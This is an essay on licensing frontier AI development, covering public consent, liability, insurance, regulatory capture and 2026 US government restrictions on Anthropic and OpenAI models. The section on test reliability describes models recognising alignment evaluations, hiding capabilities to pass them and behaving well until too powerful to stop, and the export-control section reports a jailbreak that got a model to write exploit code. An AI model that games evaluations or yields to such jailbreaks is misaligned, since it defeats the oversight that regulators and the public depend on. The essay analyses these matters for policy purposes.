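An older survey shows how much the wording matters. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose a single option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Only about 26% of voters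 and 15% of researchers chose technology companies. Voters trusted national governments less than researchers did, so a national licence may not reassure them.

The second question was, "In your opinion, what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" The choices were to pause, slow down, maintain or accelerate progress. Voters were more likely than researchers to want a slowdown, and they thought AI risks were more likely and more harmful. But none of the choices fit someone who wanted to keep up the pace under stricter rules, which is roughly what a supporter of licensing might want. The sample of researchers was also weak, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people to find 120.

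Neither survey measured what chance of catastrophe people would accept for which benefits. Even a survey that did would only record opinions, and would not give anyone permission to take the risk. Similarly, someone who needs a licence to set off fireworks in a street would still need one if 70% of the residents told a pollster that he seemed careful.

### People in other countries

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even if every American voted for a licence in a referendum, roughly 96% of those at risk would have had no say. Lazar argues that when a government authorises a social media company to exercise power over people who are not its citizens, the authorisation seems morally irrelevant to them. His argument is at least as strong when the company might kill them.

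Other states could consent through a treaty. If every state had to agree, each of about 200 governments would have a veto, which is the same problem that individual consent raises with eight billion people. If a majority of states were enough, they might still represent a minority of humanity. Many governments are also dictatorships, whose consent is weak evidence of what their people would accept. Rost reports that some prominent researchers regard developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition, but no existing institution could give that consent.

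In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore proposes a worldwide public consultation on AI. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, if anything, and what it should never do. Groups of people would then discuss the results online. If time allowed, every country would hold a citizens' assembly, and a referendum where possible, before a final global assembly. The first step is technically feasible, since Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week in 2025.

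Landemore accepts that the participants in such a consultation might not be representative, which would limit its legitimacy, and that AI models could distort their answers. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a reasonable defence of a document people can amend, but a weaker defence of permission to take an irreversible risk. The companies asking the questions would also be seeking the approval. The result would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite but no court enforces.

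People abroad may already have some legal protection. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. Human rights treaties protect the right to life, and courts and monitoring bodies have held that states must protect people from threats as well as not kill them. This duty covers threats from private companies. It also extends to people in other countries, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad that originates in their territory. On this argument, the American government has a duty to the farmer in Malawi even though she can't vote in American elections.

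The hardest step is showing that such an uncertain threat triggers the duty. When police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues rely instead on cases about dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip near people's homes. In those cases, the court required states to regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity. They add that the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to act on reasonably foreseeable threats, and has considered harm from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away.

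These precedents involve better-understood dangers. In the Istanbul rubbish-tip case, experts had warned of a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people. Courts have also sometimes been stricter with claimants. In 1997 the European court turned away people who objected to a new licence for a nuclear power station near their homes, because they had not shown that it put them in specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues want to require developers to prove that their products are safe, but acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support.

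The right to life can also count in favour of AI, since AI might cure diseases. States have some freedom to choose how they protect people, so a government might argue that reporting rules and inspections were enough without a licence.

Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, where it would matter most. The United States has joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but denies that the treaty protects people abroad, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. If a court agreed, it could order a government to reduce the danger from its AI companies, but this would not give the government any right to accept the remaining danger on behalf of people in other countries.

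## When is permission in advance better than liability, disclosure or a ban?

A legislature with a good claim to accept some risk on the public's behalf must still decide how to control it. It could require developers to get permission before they train a model, let victims sue them afterwards, make them publish what they know, or ban development.

The most general philosophical argument for requiring permission comes from *Licensing Parents*, in which LaFollette (1980) made the unpopular proposal that people should need a licence to raise a child. He argued that the activities for which almost everyone accepts licences, such as driving and surgery, have three things in common: they can harm other people, they take competence to do safely, and a moderately reliable test can show who is competent. He thought all three were true of parenting too. In 2010 he added that the benefits of licensing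 must also outweigh the reasons against it, as Cohen points out in *The Harm Principle and Parental Licensing*.

Frontier AI easily meets the condition about harm, since even people who doubt that AI could cause extinction can accept that a model might help criminals attack a hospital. The condition about competence is harder to judge. Safe development clearly takes skill in security and testing, but a company with the best staff might still not know how to control a system more capable than those people. Whether the benefits outweigh the costs depends on the figures in the break-even calculation, especially how many dangerous models a review would stop, which depends on how good the tests are.

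LaFollette's argument also assumes that the activity is acceptable when people do it well. Contract killing harms others and takes skill, and an examiner could probably devise a test for it, but nobody thinks it should be licensed. Some prohibitionists see frontier AI the same way and think nobody should build such systems, however carefully. Others object only because nobody yet knows how to build them safely, and a good enough test could change their minds.

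Shields (2020), in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*, suggests judging parental licensing by the same standard as needle exchanges, because some parents will abuse their children whatever the state does. Needle exchanges make drug use less dangerous without approving of it. For frontier AI, this is the independence argument, and anyone making it still has to show that development would continue without a licence.

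### When the threat of damages works

Drivers are careful partly because they need a licence and partly because they have to pay for the damage they cause. For many activities, liability alone makes people careful enough. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that help to decide between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

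Liability doesn't require the state to know which precautions work. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and it usually knows its own product better than an official does. Courts are also needed only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. But lawsuits are expensive. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

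Liability works badly when the harm is greater than the company's assets. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a precaution costs an AI company $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so the company ought to take it. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million. The company would have to be worth $400 billion for the reduction in its expected liability to cover the cost of the precaution.

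The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker if victims can't tell whom to sue. If they could trace only one attack in four to the AI model that helped the attacker, courts could restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm by making it pay four times the harm in each traced case. But larger damages are more likely to exceed what the developer can pay.

Another weakness of liability is that under the usual rule, negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. A careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to do less of the dangerous activity. Shavell adds that courts find it hard to include some decisions, such as those about research and development, in their standard of care. A judge could ask whether a developer tested its model properly but would be less likely to ask whether it should have trained the model at all, while a licensing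 authority could ask both.

Liability can still do much to prevent smaller harms. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a judgment of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid it in 2025, but it would probably have bankrupted many AI start-ups. So the threat of a lawsuit gives the richest developers a good reason to prevent fraud or a billion-dollar cyberattack, but not enough reason to prevent a pandemic that costs trillions.

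The threat of damages can't deter a company from causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that governments have it too. The company's executives would also die, so they already have a strong personal reason to prevent extinction, but liability can't make them take other people's losses into account as it normally would. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes making executives personally liable because fines might mean little to such rich companies. Personal liability could help with disasters that the executives survive.

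The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests punishing companies for smaller accidents that have the same causes as an uninsurable disaster would. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and does $1 million of damage, and experts think that one in 10,000 such escapes would cause a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add $100 million to the damages to cover that risk. Trout objects that this may violate the constitutional right to due process, that courts would struggle to estimate the odds, and that companies might decide that hiring good lawyers is a more reliable investment than improving safety. Smaller accidents suitable for these penalties may also be hard to find.

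Disclosure works best when the people at risk can act on what they learn. If customers know a product is dangerous, they will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even without lawsuits. But someone who has never bought an AI product can't protect themselves from a catastrophe by reading a developer's safety report. The report may still help a court decide whether the developer was careless, or a legislature decide whether to require a licence.

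The state can use more than one of these methods. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell compared a regulator that knows too little about each company with courts that can't always make companies pay. He found that neither regulation nor liability was always better, and that using both was generally best. Libertarian critics of AI licensing, such as Adam Thierer, would rely on existing tools like self-regulation and lawsuits. This is reasonable for many harms, but the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from taking a risk if it will never have to pay for the harm.

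### What a required trial changes

Permission in advance can produce evidence before anyone gets hurt, which is another advantage over lawsuits. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation combines required tests with the power to refuse approval, and that each makes the other more effective. A drug company runs the trials the regulator wants because it needs approval, and the regulator can make an informed decision because it has the results.

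Regulators usually want more evidence than a company would gather for itself, so requiring approval leads companies to do more testing. Companies also have a reason to behave well, because they will need approval for other products later. Drug companies earn the most from their newest medicines, and a good reputation with the regulator can get those medicines approved faster. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have a similar reason to cooperate.

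A required trial also affects which products reach the regulator. Suppose a new drug would earn $1 billion and its trial costs $100 million. The company will run the trial only if it thinks the chance of approval is above 10%, so it will drop its worst candidates before applying. An AI developer has usually paid for training already, and the final tests are much cheaper than training. If the tests cost $1 million and the model would also earn $1 billion, even a 0.2% chance of approval makes it worth applying. An AI regulator should therefore expect more doubtful applications than a drug regulator, unless developers need permission before training.

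Any regulator can mistakenly approve something harmful or block something safe. A stricter standard means fewer harmful approvals but more safe products blocked, and only better evidence can reduce both mistakes. Drug officials have a personal reason to be too strict, because the public hears about people killed by an approved drug, while patients who would have benefited from a rejected one may never know. AI officials might feel the opposite pressure, because a developer would complain loudly if its model were blocked, and nobody could point to the disaster that the refusal had prevented.

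Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the system for medicines would work for frontier AI without major changes.

| What approval regulation needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite thing to approve | A molecule | A model that developers and users keep modifying |
| Harms that tests can measure | Mostly familiar ones, such as liver damage | Some that nobody has seen or imagined |
| Tests that the regulator can observe | Registered trials, with outside scientists involved | Often private tests with incomplete records |
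| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers deal mainly in approved drugs | Large training runs need visible data centres, but small modifications don't |
| Little danger before approval | A failed drug stays on the shelf | A thief can copy an unreleased model |

Drug regulators have trouble enforcing their rules too. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later. Close oversight can also require a large staff. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

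Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The American government gained the power to remove bad drugs from sale in 1906, began reviewing new drugs before sale in the 1930s, and first required proof that they worked in 1962. Each step depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators could also start with simple reporting rules and learn from them. But drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that this is a poor way to learn about harms we may not recover from.

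### How reliable must the test be?

LaFollette accepted that tests would be imperfect, since some good drivers panic and fail their driving test and some bad ones pass by luck. He cited a questionnaire from Nashville General Hospital as evidence that a test for parents was possible. It placed 20% of interviewees in a high-risk group, and a year later serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest.

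But suppose the breakdowns affected 9% of high-risk families and 2% of the others. Refusing a licence to everyone in the high-risk group would prevent about half of the breakdowns, but would also turn away ten harmless families for every harmful one. Shields explains that this problem arises because abuse is rare, so it would affect any licensing system, not just one with crude tests. Shields still thinks a moderately accurate test could be worth using, because avoiding abuse matters more to a child than becoming a parent matters to an adult.

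Dangerous AI models may be rare too, so a test that caught most of them would probably block many safe ones. LaFollette thought a test could be "considerably less reliable" when the activity might do enormous harm and the licence imposed only a minor burden. An AI licence might impose a large burden, but the possible harm is also far greater than anything LaFollette had in mind.

His reasoning justifies blocking safe models, but it doesn't make a test better at finding dangerous ones. A test that catches one dangerous model in 20 may be worth running if it is cheap, but it gives us almost no reason to trust a model that passes.

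Recent evidence suggests that missed dangers are a serious problem. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers never intended. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

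In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result, but it may have, just as drivers are more careful when they think the passenger is an examiner. If so, the evaluation may not show how the model behaves when the possibility of a test doesn't occur to it.

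In the earlier example of a test that detects 60% of dangerous models, a clean result lowered the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4%. But if half of the models the test would have caught recognise it and hide what they can do, the test detects only 30% of dangerous models, and the estimate should fall only to about 7%. The real situation could be worse, because the most capable models may be both the most dangerous and the best at recognising tests.

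Improving the tests is also harder than it would be for LaFollette's tests for parents. He suggested testing all prospective parents and following the families for years to find out which results predicted abuse, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Researchers can use a substitute, such as whether a model cheats when nothing indicates that it is being monitored, much as drug regulators often accept a shrinking tumour as a sign that a medicine works. Doctors can eventually check whether patients with smaller tumours live longer, but researchers have no way to check whether the models that cheat are the ones that would cause a catastrophe.

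LaFollette also wanted to let people who failed try again, which would correct many mistaken refusals. For AI, retries would give dangerous models more chances to pass. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of exposing a dangerous model, the model would have a 78% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Its developer could also retrain it between attempts, which might teach it to pass the test without making it safer.

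If the test is weak, a licence certifies only that the company ran it and found nothing alarming, not that the model is safe. This is still useful because the company had to look for problems and the regulator has a record of the results.

LaFollette thought that if the tests for an activity were bad enough, the state should stop regulating it until better ones existed. A prohibitionist would say that people should stop the activity instead. LaFollette's answer makes sense for parenting, because someone has to raise children and most parents do it tolerably well. Nobody has to train a more powerful AI model this year, though a delay would mean a loss for people waiting for its benefits. The lack of a good test therefore weakens the case for a licence, but it doesn't show whether open development or a ban should replace it.

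Assigning the burden of proof doesn't avoid this choice, because without a good test, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. *Keep the Future Human* proposes putting the burden on developers through liability instead, by treating uncontrollable systems as "abnormally dangerous" unless a developer can show otherwise. A developer could then start without permission, but a court would eventually need the same evidence, which is missing without a good test.

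The burden of proof affects who has a reason to look for evidence about safety. If a licence is worth $10 billion to a company, it will gladly spend a few hundred million on research that might satisfy the regulator. It will also prefer tests that its models can pass, so the regulator would have to decide which tests count.

### Licensing the company

Inspectors can check some licence conditions without predicting what a model will do. They can hire people to try to break into a data centre, or ask the staff to halt a training run and time how long it takes. Both tests assess the company, just as a driving test assesses the driver and not each journey.

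This is one reason to regulate large developers instead of particular models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball gives several others. Developers change their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, which would leave the regulator with no finished product to approve. Many legal thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the initial stage. A company is easier to identify than a model, and rules for it can cover its research and the models it uses only internally.

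A regulator licensing a company could consider how it had handled past accidents. But the company's record with weaker models may be a poor guide to how it would handle a far stronger one. The licence would therefore need to limit how much more capable each new model could be than the last, and somebody would have to measure the models to enforce that limit. The licence also wouldn't control what outsiders do with a model after the company releases it for anyone to modify.

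### Insurers and private certifiers

Ball supports rules for companies but not a central government regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. Insurers, for example, could do some of a regulator's work. If the law required every frontier developer to have insurance, a company that no insurer would cover could not operate, so insurers would in effect issue licences. Unlike officials, they would lose money if they misjudged the risk.

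Insurance can make people less careful, however, because someone else pays for their accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer watches its customers closely or charges the riskier ones more. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks that whether mandatory insurance reduced harm would depend on how the requirement was designed. A law that made many companies buy about $100 million of cover would achieve little, since insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would buy their policies from their own subsidiaries.

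Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure themselves against specified catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion and not through their own subsidiaries. After talking to insurers, Trout expected them to charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to offer very little above $500 million. The requirement could therefore unintentionally stop AI development. To prevent this, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as operators of nuclear power stations did. If developers refused, the government would make the insurance industry offer the cover jointly.

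Even $2 billion is tiny compared with a disaster that costs trillions. Once the damage passes the policy's limit, the insurer loses nothing more, so it has as little incentive to prevent further damage as a company that can't pay for it. Trout answers that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction if the two have related causes. This is plausible for stolen models, but less so for a model that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

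The government could insure the largest risks itself and charge developers a fee for each training run. Trout warns against basing such fees on a crude measure. The US government charged nuclear operators according to each plant's power output, so the fee gave them no reason to improve safety except by reducing output. A fee based only on computation would have the same fault. Trout would base the fee on risk estimates from experts, including the developers, and pay them in a way that rewards honest answers.

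Ball proposes voluntary certification. The government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers met them. A developer that joined would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, so people could see which approach worked best. They might also compete by being lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against this.

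LaFollette would have accepted something similar for parents, such as tax breaks for those who got a licence and closer supervision of those who didn't. Shields objects that poor families would need the money and would have to risk failing an unreliable test, while rich families could skip the test. Likewise, a small developer that one lawsuit could ruin would have a strong reason to join Ball's scheme, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars could stay out. Protection from lawsuits also removes one reason to be careful, so the scheme would reduce harm overall only if certification prevented more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

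### Who would write the tests?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Licensing is especially open to this, because a rule that keeps out incompetent newcomers can keep out competent ones too. According to *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry, it is unclear whether licensing improves the quality of what consumers get, and people are suspicious because many trades are enthusiastic about their own licences.

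AI companies have attracted the same suspicion. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026 "regulatory capture". One worry is that the leading companies would help write the standards, and Trout says that almost all the relevant expertise is in the industry. If a company persuaded the regulator to require a test the company already ran, it would pay nothing extra, while its rivals would have to change their methods. Another worry is that small companies would find the rules much harder to afford. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 0.5% of a company's revenue if it earned $10 billion, but half if it earned $100 million.

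Supporters of licensing can reply that training a frontier model already costs too much for most small companies, and that the law can exempt developers below a certain size. This reply gets weaker if better methods make powerful models cheap to train. The concentration that critics fear may also help make licensing practical, since Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when an industry has only a few large companies, because the regulator can watch them all.

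Replacing the regulator with an insurer wouldn't remove the problem. Trout wants a single insurer, ideally owned by the developers, because a single insurer would keep more of the benefit of its spending on safety. But Trout recognises that if companies had to pay only when they fell below the industry's normal safety standard, such an insurer could have a reason to keep that standard low, since it would then face fewer claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

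Support from AI companies doesn't show that a rule is bad. Doctors favour medical licensing, and patients have good reasons to favour it too. Opponents of AI rules may also have money at stake. More useful questions are what the rule would make its supporters do that they don't already do, and whether a competent newcomer could comply with it.

Officials can also abuse licensing powers. Shields worries less about inaccurate tests for parents than about the people who would apply them, because authorities in Canada and Australia took large numbers of indigenous children from their families under racist policies. Refusing a company a licence is a much smaller wrong, but a government could threaten refusal to control a widely used model's answers about politics. LaFollette thought that appeals, and the chance to face a different examiner next time, would protect applicants from prejudice, but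 a country with one AI regulator and five applicants would have no other examiner. The law could let a developer ask an independent laboratory to repeat the tests, but few laboratories outside the companies would have the staff.

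## What do actual licensing rules and bills assume about the practice?

Every law on frontier AI has to settle what happens when officials can't tell whether a model is safe. Some laws let the developer go ahead, and others make it wait. This default often shows what legislators think of the activity better than the preamble does. In the summer of 2026, the US government got two leading developers to hold back new models, although no American statute required a licence and the president had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

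### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump responded to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order opens by praising the AI industry and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", so it assumes that companies should build frontier AI. Its rules for new models cover only their release, and only the danger that they will help hackers.

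Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Under another clause, none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, the president's adviser, secured that clause, according to *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026).

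The president probably couldn't have created a compulsory licence by executive order in any case. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security) argues that he would have needed a statute, and the order cites none. It also notes that the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, not at public release. The order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with those partners, so it could be kept from the public long after the 30 days end.

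On paper, then, the default is release. A company can skip the review, and it can still release its model if the review is inconclusive. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that this would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find a problem.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

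The default changed within two weeks, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it would need a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

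An official told Axios that the government acted because another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, a technique known as jailbreaking. The government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the models, which it wanted locked down until it had strengthened its own computer systems. The official thought this might take a few weeks. The other company was Amazon, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models.

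Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that it had found other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier models. Anthropic had a commercial reason to say this, but the government could have answered by explaining what made Fable different.

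Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and four days later lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the technique Amazon found. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic therefore had conditional permission to operate, which the government could withdraw.

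### OpenAI's limited preview

The government dealt with OpenAI less formally. In late June two White House offices asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said the administration made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and was not suddenly becoming stricter.

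OpenAI began a limited preview of the model on 26 June. It said in the announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran more tests. Sam Altman later said that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

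*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) called this a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company.

The official may have been right about the law, but a company can be legally free to release a model and still be afraid to. Suppose OpenAI had thought that ignoring the request carried a 30% chance of an order like the one against Anthropic, and that such an order would cost it $2 billion. The expected loss from ignoring the request would have been $600 million, so OpenAI would have waited even if the delay cost $500 million. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article on the system, thinks the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat. The threat may not have been the only reason OpenAI agreed, since Axios's source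 said the company had been working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

### A framework that stayed secret

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished on time, and on 4 August they showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House did not publish the framework, although only the tests and the threshold for coverage were classified, according to The Next Web.

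Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that it covers closed models, meaning those people can use only through the developer, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the company would keep the model in a secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the review, so no single office would be responsible for it.

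The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is strange if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from hackers, because a developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall an open one. The exclusion makes more sense if officials assumed that open models would stay well behind the best closed ones, or if they mainly wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Without a published explanation, we can't tell which.

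In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. On 29 September the administration announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented them as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

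The August framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know about it, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. That week, a White House task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day period, due to end in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last two subjects go well beyond the hacking abilities that the June order covered.

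### Licensing without known standards

Conner and Ball both call the American system a de facto licence, though their politics differ. Conner works for a progressive think tank, while Ball worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI. Neither denies that frontier models can be dangerous.

Ball's main complaint, in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), is that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. Ball expected the officials to refuse every general release until they had a standard, but Fable returned five days after the essay appeared, and GPT-5.6 came out about a week later, before the framework was finished. These releases still support the complaint. A competitor could learn from Anthropic's case that it should block one particular jailbreak, but not how many others it had to block or what had satisfied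 the officials about GPT-5.6.

An unpredictable delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Ball also argues that developers need large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards. This argument is good for minor jailbreaks, which a company can fix as people find them, but much weaker for a model that might enable a disaster the first time someone bypassed its safeguards.

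Conner is more worried about favouritism. The government could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner has no evidence that it did either, but objects that it could and that nobody outside would find out.

### Can a justified restriction still be wrong?

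Suppose a health inspector closes a restaurant whose kitchen is full of *Salmonella*. The inspector gives no reason and relies on a law that may not apply to restaurants, and the owner has nowhere to appeal. The closure prevents an outbreak, but we wouldn't want inspectors to have this power, because the next one might close a clean restaurant over a grudge. Rawls made the same point about officials who frame innocent people.

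The restrictions on Mythos and Fable might have been justified as a response to a real danger. A lasting system also needs legal authority, published reasons and a right of appeal.

The legal authority was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department relied on two powers. A 2018 statute lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing regulation lets it require a licence when something might reach foreign military intelligence. But it had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.

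A bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors doubted the department already had that power. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that the department acted illegally. Mayer Brown also thinks the fear of foreign spies had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a licence covering every foreigner in the world.

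An emergency might excuse a government for acting on doubtful authority if it answered for its actions afterwards, as Shue wanted interrogators to do. It could go to Congress immediately, explain what it did and ask for proper authority with limits. Conner recommends giving the president a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

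The lack of published reasons affects the procedure, and it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the restriction was justified in substance. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable protected hardly anyone. The government may have had a good answer that it didn't publish, perhaps that Fable could do more than the demonstration showed.

They also can't rule out a bad motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The export controls could look like part of the same dispute. OpenAI had to delay its model too, which is some evidence against this, but the government asked OpenAI and ordered Anthropic.

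There are good reasons for some secrecy. A published jailbreak could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. Driving examiners deal with the same problem by telling learners which skills they need but not which route they will take. Tech Policy Press proposes something similar for AI. Officials would keep their attack tests classified but publish a measure of computation or capability, so that developers would know whether they were subject to review. Secrecy can also be temporary. Anthropic described the jailbreak publicly on 30 June, after blocking it.

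The right of appeal was the weakest part. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. That is one of the few claims available, because the 2018 statute exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency. Lifting the controls may also have given the court a reason to dismiss the case, since judges rarely rule on a restriction that has ended.

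OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because it received a request rather than an order, and the June executive order creates no enforceable rights. When a company doesn't need permission, there is no refusal to challenge in court. A company that officials pressure into cooperating can therefore have less protection than one that needs a licence by law.

How much this matters depends partly on how long it lasts. A government that has just learned of a serious flaw can reasonably act first and explain a few weeks later. A permanent review system whose requirements companies must guess is much harder to excuse.

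### Bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted any of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. Bills that don't pass before the session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Democratic-controlled Congress.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, goes furthest, because it would stop development when evidence of safety is lacking. It would ban superintelligence, but for other advanced AI it would pause development and then leave federal officials to decide what to approve. Because the bill defines superintelligence so broadly, the official who classified a model might be deciding whether anyone could ever build it.

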